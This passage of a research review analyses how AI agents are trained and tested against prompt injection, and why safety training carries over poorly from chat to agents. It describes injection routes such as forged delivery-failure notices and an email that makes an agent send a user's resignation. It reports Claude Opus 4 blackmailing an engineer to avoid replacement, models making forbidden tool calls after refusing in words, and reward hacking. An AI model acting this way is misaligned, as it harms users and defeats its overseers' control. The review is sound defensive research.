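The scores recover in the last row because some large updates are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

For four of the models, when a call made three or more changes and the model got the records wrong, its reply was still exactly correct 50% to 64% of the time. In security training, such an error could reward the wrong behavior. Suppose an injection tells an email agent to forward all mail to an outsider. The agent obeys, and the simulated tool confirms the change but never records it. A program that checks the final records would count the attack as failed and reward the agent as if it had resisted. ToolHazard avoided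 this problem because its tools were working programs.

The scoring is strict. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved values such as the exact time of the call, which no model could predict and which may not matter for training. Other errors were more serious. When asked to simulate adding three valid wildlife sightings, four models rejected them for invented reasons, such as supposedly impossible latitudes.

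Letting the models reason first barely helped. On calls that changed records, accuracy ranged from 10.0% to 23.0% without reasoning and from 19.0% to 24.7% with it. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu, Hui and colleagues fine-tuned for this task got about 27% of these calls right.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can imitate synthetic software, because the reference programs are machine-written. The difference from real services is harder to measure. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents before release. The agents saw the real tools' formats, but any tool that could change something returned invented replies. The tests caught faulty tool calls but could not cover delays, side effects or the behavior of the systems behind the tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to turn clean simulated results into realistic ones,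 as roboticists do for motion, but they have not tested the idea.

Simulation accuracy may matter less for some tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) argues that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the world perfectly, and cites search agents that learned about as well from simulated searches as from real ones. But searches don't change records, and models are worst at simulating calls that do.

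### Google Workspace's catalog of attacks

Google fits part of its training data to known attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how the company protects the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs:

1. Google collects attacks from its own testers, from automated attack programs, from outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and from public disclosures.
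2. Staff reproduce each attack, remove duplicates, record its technique and likely impact, and assign someone to deal with it.
3. A system called Simula generates synthetic variants of the attacks.
4. Google uses some variants to retrain its attack detectors and keeps others for validation. It also uses synthetic data to revise the instructions given to models that act as defenses, and to train Gemini itself to ignore injections.
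5. Google runs simulated attacks on its products with and without each new defense and compares the results.

For urgent threats, staff can change fixed rules, such as when the assistant must ask the user for confirmation, without waiting to retrain a model.

There is little published evidence that this training works. The only figure is a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, which measures the supply of data rather than its effect on security. Gavish writes that training Gemini this way reduced the success rate of attacks without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates, numbers of attempts or results against adaptive attackers. The validation data could also make the defenses look better than they are. If Google splits the variants at random, versions of the same attack will end up in both training and validation, and a good result will show only the weakest kind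 of transfer. Holding out whole families of attacks, or all attacks discovered after a certain date, would be a harder test.

### Why a log of attacks goes out of date

Attackers, unlike a robot's motors, respond to a new defense. The logs contain the attacks that people found after a certain number of tries against the old agent, but security in deployment depends on what they would find with as many tries against the retrained one. An attack generator could therefore reproduce the logs perfectly and still miss the next attack, just as training the Go program KataGo against known ring-shaped attacks left it open to a bigger ring. Logs also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which may be the most successful ones.

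Even the harmless part of a log can mislead a developer who fits only its averages. Suppose a real inbox contains 1,000 messages, ten of which are delivery failure notices. These notices often quote the message that could not be delivered. An attacker can forge the user's address as the sender and write to an address that doesn't exist, and the notice then carries the attacker's text into the user's inbox. The developer fits a generator to the inbox's average length and tone:

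| Type of message | Average words | Share with a polite phrase | Real inbox | Generated inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work messages | 100 | 40% | 600 | 607 |
| Newsletters | 250 | 20% | 390 | 393 |
| Delivery failure notices | 150 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| All messages | | | 159 words, 31.8% polite | 159 words, 32.1% polite |

The averages for generated and real inboxes match almost perfectly. Suppose that after training, the agent obeys 1% of injections in work messages and newsletters but 40% of those in failure notices, which did not appear in its training. Tests in generated inboxes will show an attack success rate of 1%. If attackers used message types in the same proportions as ordinary senders, the real rate would be 1.4%. But an attacker who sent only failure notices would succeed 40% of the time.

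Better measures of fit may not catch the omission. Mehri and colleagues use one that penalizes a simulator for behavior it leaves out:

Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c. If failure notices make up 1% of real messages and one in 10,000 generated ones, they contribute 0.01 × log(100), or about 0.05. The best simulators scored about 0.26 on coding, so this gap would hardly stand out. The measure weights each type by how common it is, whereas an attacker cares only about whether it works. A developer should therefore also list every route by which outsiders can get text to the agent, including routes that never appear in the logs, and make sure the generator covers each one.

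### Fitting the users and varying the attacks

These results suggest matching the harmless part of the environment closely to real use and varying the attacks far beyond anything in the logs. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested the combination. Ordinary users aren't searching for the agent's weak points, so good average performance with realistic users is a sensible goal, and fitting a simulator to real conversations did improve an assistant. Variety matters more for attacks. Malware detectors trained on varied attacks still failed against new pieces of code, and PIPETTE's more varied injections produced the strongest defenses. Tan and colleagues varied their robot's estimated properties more than its measured ones, and similar reasoning applies to attacks because a developer usually knows much less about the next attack than about ordinary mail.

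Artificial attacks would stand out against realistic mail, so the agent could learn to spot machine-written text instead of malicious instructions, a shortcut much like checking the sender's address. To prevent this, the generator would have to put attacks inside the same realistic messages and include harmless requests that look a little like attacks. Fitting the generator to real mail also requires access to that mail, which is private.

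A direct test would be to train four agents, one for each combination of generic or fitted mail with a narrow or wide range of attacks, and then expose each to adaptive attackers in a copy of a real inbox. If the inference is right, fitted mail should mainly help the agent complete more tasks and raise fewer false alarms, while a wider range of attacks should mainly lower the attack success rate.

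## Browser and coding agents facing outside attackers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have trained agents against simulated attacks and then released them publicly, so anyone can attack them. The companies' reports cover conditions closer to real use than the academic experiments do, but it is harder to tell what caused the results, because a company often changes the model, its training and the surrounding safeguards at the same time.

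### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often in accounts where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find injections before outsiders do:

1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections that make the browser agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money.
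2. While it works on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
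5. Staff use the records to improve other defenses, such as monitoring and the safety instructions the agent receives.
6. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same loop.

In one attack the system found, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation.

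The attacker sees the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI reports that the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In response to one new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users.

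OpenAI did not publish an attack success rate from before or after the update, the number of attempts behind its findings, or a count of attacks on real users. It also gave no figures for how well the retrained agent does ordinary tasks. The post is good evidence that the loop finds serious attacks, but it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. Two earlier findings are also reasons for caution. The attackers in academic studies kept repeating a few templates, and the Go programs lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of training. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

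### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. A user asks Gemini to summarize unread emails, one of which comes from an attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a tool call that sends the user's private information to the attacker.

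The attacker has to write the email without knowing what private information the inbox holds, and may not know exactly what the user will ask. The ideal injection is

x\* = argmax E[S(x, d, u)]

where S is 1 if injection x makes Gemini send out private data d after request u, and 0 if it doesn't. The average is over the data and requests of real users. Since the attacker can't see those, the attacks in the paper maximize the success rate on N invented examples instead:

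(1/N) Σ S(x, dᵢ, uᵢ)

The team then scores the finished injection on examples that played no part in writing it.

Attackers therefore face a reality gap too, because an injection they perfected on invented inboxes may fail in real ones. Shi and colleagues are most concerned about injections that work in many contexts, since an attacker can write one with little effort and use it on many people at once. An attacker can also narrow the gap by opening an account and practicing on the real product.

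The first tests were on Gemini 2.0. Many defenses that had done well against a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacks changed slightly. More capable models were not always safer, and some that were better at following instructions were easier to attack.

Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples and tested it with adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues conclude that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably hurting its performance on other tasks. This is encouraging, since hardened malware detectors often got worse at classifying ordinary files. But Shi and colleagues also call the training "clearly not sufficient" by itself, because it improves resistance to known attacks and nobody can list all the possible ones.

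These tests were on the model itself, without the other safeguards in Google's products, so those safeguards can't account for the results. But Gemini 2.5 was also a newer model than Gemini 2.0, so a difference between the two would not show what the fine-tuning contributed unless someone also tested Gemini 2.5 without the fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's browser agent with and without safeguards

Anthropic trains its Claude models on simulated web content that contains prompt injections, and rewards them for recognizing the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. Its products also use separate classifiers to scan untrusted content for injections.

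Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome browser extension when it released Claude Opus 4.5. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could combine many techniques already known to work. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with each figure based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
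|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate by 80% to 86% for every model. Changing the model had less effect. Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Sonnet 4, and without the improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 42% lower than for Sonnet 4.5. With the improved safeguards, the difference between Opus 4.5 and the two Sonnet models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

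Most of the fall from 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the new ones would have happened without changing the model, since Sonnet 4.5 reached 1.9% with the new safeguards. The overall fall therefore doesn't show how much the training in simulated web content helped. The figures for the models alone can't isolate the effect of that training either, because Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ in much more than their practice against injections.

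Anthropic acknowledges that even a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

### One model on different surfaces

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted attacks much better in a coding environment than when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported the figures from the model's system card, where Anthropic publishes its test results. In the coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. In the graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

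Those last two percentages are exactly 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios. As in CAISI's test, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate less than they would have if each attempt were independent, so a few scenarios must have been much harder to attack than the rest.

A company that tested this model only on coding would have concluded that it was immune. Coding was one of the weak points of a later model, Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. But in coding tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 without added safeguards in 27 of 40 scenarios.

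Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, though the true success rate could still be about 2%. The source of the attacks matters more than this uncertainty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its browser test reused attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Some of them still worked on newer models without added safeguards. If the Opus 5 test also reused attacks developed against an older model, it did not include an attacker who had studied Opus 5.

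### Attacks written by people

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers to build a benchmark from the entries. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, tools and graphical computer use. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making payments, and Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models.

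The results for Anthropic's models exclude its specific protections against prompt injection:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, so its true attack success rate for one attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below the other two models' rates. For 15 attempts, its rate was 4.1% in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero with tools.

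The best result from another developer was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. But extra safeguards would normally improve those models' results, so they are unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead.

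Even Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 include runs in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answered. Anthropic left its cyber and biology classifiers on, and Opus 4.8 took over when one of them blocked a request. This happened in 23% of runs overall and about half of coding runs. It doesn't seem to have affected the result much, since one of 1,653 attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered and four of 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 did.

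People wrote the competition's attacks, but Anthropic used them as a fixed set. Anthropic notes that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the benchmark afterward, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore reports results only for models that were not targets, which makes the comparison between models fairer. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% thus measures its resistance to attacks written for other models, and people who could tailor their attacks to Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

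The benchmark also changes as Gray Swan adds attacks. The Decoder gives rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 4.8% in the September results, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun running the tests with the fallback to an older model. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is therefore hard to compare with the earlier rates. The improvements from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 are more reliable because both models in each pair were tested in the same set of results.

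### People and automated attackers

Developers disagree somewhat about whether people or automated systems find better attacks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. About a month later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found strategies its human testers had missed. Both could be right if people and programs tend to find different attacks. In that case, a developer who relies on only one of them would miss many attacks.

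The overlap between their discoveries would help show how much remains. Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations. If an automated attacker finds a strategies, people find b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / c

Suppose an automated attacker finds 40 strategies and people find 20, with five in common. The estimated total is then 160. The two searches have found 55 different strategies, so about 105 remain undiscovered. If they had 15 in common, they would have found 45 of an estimated 53, leaving about eight undiscovered.

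The formula assumes that all strategies are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Easy strategies are likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The formula also requires a rule for deciding when two attacks use the same strategy. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than OpenAI's statement that its attacker found something new, because it would also count what people found and the attacker missed.

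### An attacker trained on earlier models

Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. The test's safeguards are "probes" that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models in the table reasoned before answering.

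| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result on the benchmark of human attacks, where its attack success rate in coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts. Here, Shade broke it in more than three quarters of the coding scenarios. The higher number of attempts explains part of the difference, but 9.26% of single attempts also succeeded. A low attack success rate on one coding test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another with a different attacker.

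From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of human attacks after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. But Shade's results barely changed, and it broke the same number of scenarios without probes. Fable 5.1 may have learned to resist the kinds of attack that people had used in competitions, but not the kinds that Shade had learned. This is only a guess, because the tests also used different scenarios.

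These results suggest that stronger models are not automatically more secure. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as less capable than its recent Opus and Mythos models (Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards), yet it resisted Shade far better than any of them. Shi and colleagues warn that a model can also resist attacks because it is bad at following instructions, including the attacker's. That seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, but Shade may have learned attacks better suited to Opus and Fable than to Sonnet.

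The probes helped, though how much depends on the measure. For Fable 5.1, they cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%. An attacker with 200 attempts can often still find one that works. The 42% figure matters more if the attacker needs only one success, and the 78% figure matters more if the user or the company is likely to notice repeated attempts.

Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker. Shade trained on the test's own scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and every failed attempt risks giving them away. But the test is also lenient to the model, because Shade trained against predecessors of the current agent π. In the notation of the first section, the worst case is an attack A(π, k) developed against π itself. In Go, attackers usually did much better once they could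 train against the new defender, and the same could happen here.

The results can also change sharply between system cards. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's card from June, gives a coding rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 with 200 attempts per scenario. In September the same model's rate was 9.70% without probes and 2.42% with them, so even the lower figure was nearly six times the June one. The September tests included fallbacks to an older model for the first time, and Gray Swan had corrected an error in some models' reasoning settings, but neither change is an obvious reason for such a large rise. Until the cause is clear, a higher rate in a later card should not be taken as a trend in the models.

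Anthropic has since released two newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but also reports that the model regressed in one respect. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the newer of the two, Fable 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### From test rates to attacks on real users

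These rates don't measure the share of real users whose agents attackers have compromised. Real attacks do occur, such as the GitHub issue whose title led a coding agent to run an attacker's code. But a rate can't be calculated from known incidents without also counting the malicious messages that agents read and ignored, and even then it would miss successful attacks that nobody noticed.

OpenAI could estimate such a rate better than outside researchers could, since it looks for attacks across its products. It could, for example, take a random sample of agent sessions, have people check the untrusted content for injections, and count how often the agent followed one. If injections are rare, the sample would have to be very large. A smaller sample would be enough if OpenAI checked a larger share of the sessions its detectors flag, but it would also have to check some unflagged sessions, or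 the estimate would leave out the attacks that the detectors miss.

Test rates may overstate the danger from one attempt by a stranger, for the reasons Anthropic gives, but they can also understate the damage from a single effective attack. In the tests, 0.07% of human attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If someone sent one such attack to each of 1,000 users and the outcomes were independent, there would be about an even chance of compromising at least one user. Anthropic's own example assumes the opposite extreme, where an email that works once compromises every agent that summarizes it, so the attacker would compromise either all 1,000 users or none. The average number of victims is the same, less than one, but a developer would have to prepare for a much larger incident.

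### Separating the effect of varied environments

The companies' figures allow several comparisons, but most involve more than one change:

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a browser, alone and with improved safeguards | Only the safeguards |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in a browser, both alone | The base model and its training |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on human attacks | The model, its training, and how often an older model answered (60% and 23% of runs) |
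| Atlas before and after its update | The agent's training and the safeguards, with no published rates |

There is good evidence that safeguards help, because Anthropic tested the same model with and without them. There is also good evidence that some newer models resist known attacks better than older ones. Retraining on those attacks is a plausible cause, and Shi and colleagues' results support this explanation. But a better base model could also contribute, and these comparisons don't measure variety in training environments. OpenAI's loop makes the attacks more varied, but the company doesn't say how many different websites or inboxes the agent practices in.

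To isolate that effect, a developer could make three copies of a model that has had no security training. The first would train on, say, 20,000 tasks that include attacks, spread across ten simulated websites, and the second on the same number spread across 1,000. The third would train on the same 1,000 websites without attacks, to show how much of any improvement comes from greater competence. All three would get the same amount of training, and the first two would face the same attack strategies and goals.

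The hardest part would be keeping the attacks equally strong. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning might find better attacks in 1,000 websites than in ten, so the copy trained on 1,000 would benefit from stronger attacks as well as more varied websites. The developer could avoid this by choosing attacks that succeed equally often against the original model in both sets of websites.

The test would run on websites built by other people, with all safeguards and fallbacks turned off. A new attacker would train against each copy using the same amount of computation, and human testers would attack all three copies without knowing which was which. The developer would also measure how many ordinary tasks each copy completed, and would repeat the whole experiment a few times because results can vary between training runs.

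Forty scenarios would be too few, because if an attacker broke one copy in 31 of them and another in 27, the difference could easily be chance. Detecting a difference that size reliably would take about 300 scenarios for each copy, or fewer if all three copies faced the same ones. OpenAI already has an automated attacker and a simulator, and Anthropic has outside testers, so the main obstacles are probably the cost of the extra training and the lack of a commercial reason to make an agent less secure on purpose.

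## Chat-based safety training carried over to agents

Anthropic has published one experiment that kept users' requests fixed in training and varied only the context around them. The experiment concerned the model's own conduct, not attacks by outsiders. Anthropic ran it as part of its response to a failure in the Claude 4 models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

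Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values.

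Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two later additions to the tests, in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

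In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or other training might have encouraged it. They favor the third explanation, that the safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

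Anthropic also repeated the safety training on a smaller model. According to *Teaching Claude why*, its shorter account of the work, the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off early. If the safety training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen. But this run focused on alignment data, so it is weak evidence on whether training in coding and other skills had contributed to the misbehavior.

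Other developers' models also behave worse with tools than in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call in the ordinary tool version. The model with the lowest figure called tools for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also named particular tools, so the wording may account for some of the gap.

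Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in *Mind the GAP* and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized, this happened 219 times, in about 4% to 5% of runs with that prompt.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the three honeypot tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The average rate of misaligned choices across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

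The team then added instructions to Claude's system prompt while it wrote the responses, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so that Sonnet 4 would learn to respond this way without them. The AI resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons. In one of the new transcripts, it listed reasons why altering performance data would be falsification and then planned to raise its complaint through proper channels.

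| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, where the AI declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In this "difficult advice" data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains the trade-offs and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. The team produced the data as follows:

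1. A model reads Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and lists principles relevant to the problem.
2. For each principle, it invents several types of request and then particular scenarios.
3. Claude drafts the user's message and revises it, partly to make it sound more like a real person.
4. Claude answers, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
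5. Claude rereads the whole exchange next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer.

Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate of misaligned choices to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting of the answer raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Both versions of the data used the same kinds of dilemma, so the quality of the answers accounted for nearly all the improvement.

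The advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment that looks for many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the honeypot results, because none of the training data resembled the assessment.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is more informative.

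### Tools that the model never needs

The environment experiment used reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started with simple chat environments on many topics. In most of them, a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into helping, and the system prompt was brief or absent.

They then made new versions of some environments by adding tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts, leaving the user's message unchanged. Some of these prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person, so it got no practice working alone.

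Mixing in the new versions made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. In their results, Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant", but in their introduction they call the reduction in misalignment substantial. The more modest description seems safer because the gain they measured was in the speed of improvement.

The gain can't have come from new topics or new kinds of harmful request, because the users' messages didn't change. It also can't have come from practice in using tools. But the tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The gain may also have come from harder practice, since a harmful request is harder to refuse when the system prompt offers a justification for it.

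The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of resemblance to the test. The honeypot tests have tools and detailed system prompts, and the original environments mostly had neither. In those environments, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when there are no tools" earned the same reward, just as "get the coin" and "run right" did in CoinRun. Adding the same few tools to some of the conversations might have been enough to make the two rules earn different rewards.

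In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that tool definitions matter by themselves. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. To find the cause, they measured a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. The table shows how often this pattern was stronger for a randomly chosen harmful request than for a randomly chosen harmless one, where chance is 50%.

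| What the model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 92.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Chat and a description of the agent's role | 93.3% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Also instructions for using tools | 89.1% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Also tool definitions in the usual format | 74.0% | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| The same definitions as plain text | 88.5% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| Definitions in the usual format, with nonsense words | 77.6% | 77.0% | 82.7% |

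The tool definitions caused the largest drop, and most of it disappeared when Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text. Replacing the words with nonsense but keeping the format barely helped. The format seems to matter more than what the tools do, perhaps because it usually appears in training when the model is supposed to act. A chat prompt padded to the same length still scored 87% to 92%, so length was not the main cause.

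If larger models work the same way, including even useless tool definitions in safety training would give the model important practice. Most of the benefit would then come from including the tool format at all, not from using many different tools. However, Pan and colleagues studied small models and harmful requests from users, whereas in the honeypot tests the model itself has something to gain.

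In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result for models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Learning to do this also made the models misbehave in other ways. Safety training in a chat format then produced good behavior in chat, but the models still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training helped. Training itself had taught the bad behavior here, whereas Kutasov and colleagues propose a different cause for blackmail. Chat-only safety training left a gap in both cases, so the gap is less likely to be peculiar to the blackmail scenario. More varied training may have helped for the same reason as the unused tools, by adding agent settings to safety training that had lacked them.

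### Better reasons or more variety

These results could mean that safety training has to cover many contexts, including ones with tools, or that variety matters less than whether the examples show good judgment and explain it. Kutasov and colleagues draw both lessons and report that the gains from their methods add together, but their evidence for the second is stronger. Rewriting the advice cut misaligned choices from 19% to about 1%, even though the advice data contained no agent settings. Adding tools and system prompts brought a small gain.

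These improvements don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, however. The instruction that Claude received while writing test-like transcripts also told it to be open and to defer to humans, and the rewriting step could change the advice as well as the explanation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a reason with a much simpler behavior. They trained a small model on math answers with the final result in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer started with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5%.

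A neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set, with no mention of boxes, gave 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. The reason clearly helped most, but much of the gain came without it. Some of the improvement in Anthropic's experiments could likewise have come from features of the text unrelated to ethics.

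Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly how the reasons given for a preference can affect what a model learns. They trained one copy of a model on documents that explained preferences for certain cheeses by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

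The cheese chats were as ambiguous as the CoinRun levels, but Li and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by telling the model the rule instead of varying the examples. Unlike a game agent, a language model can learn from an explanation, so it may need less variety in its training.

Li and colleagues also used this method to reduce agentic misalignment. They first trained models on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, then on single-turn chats. On agent tests that involved tools and resembled the blackmail scenario, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on chats that included reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 such chats, however, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without the documents.

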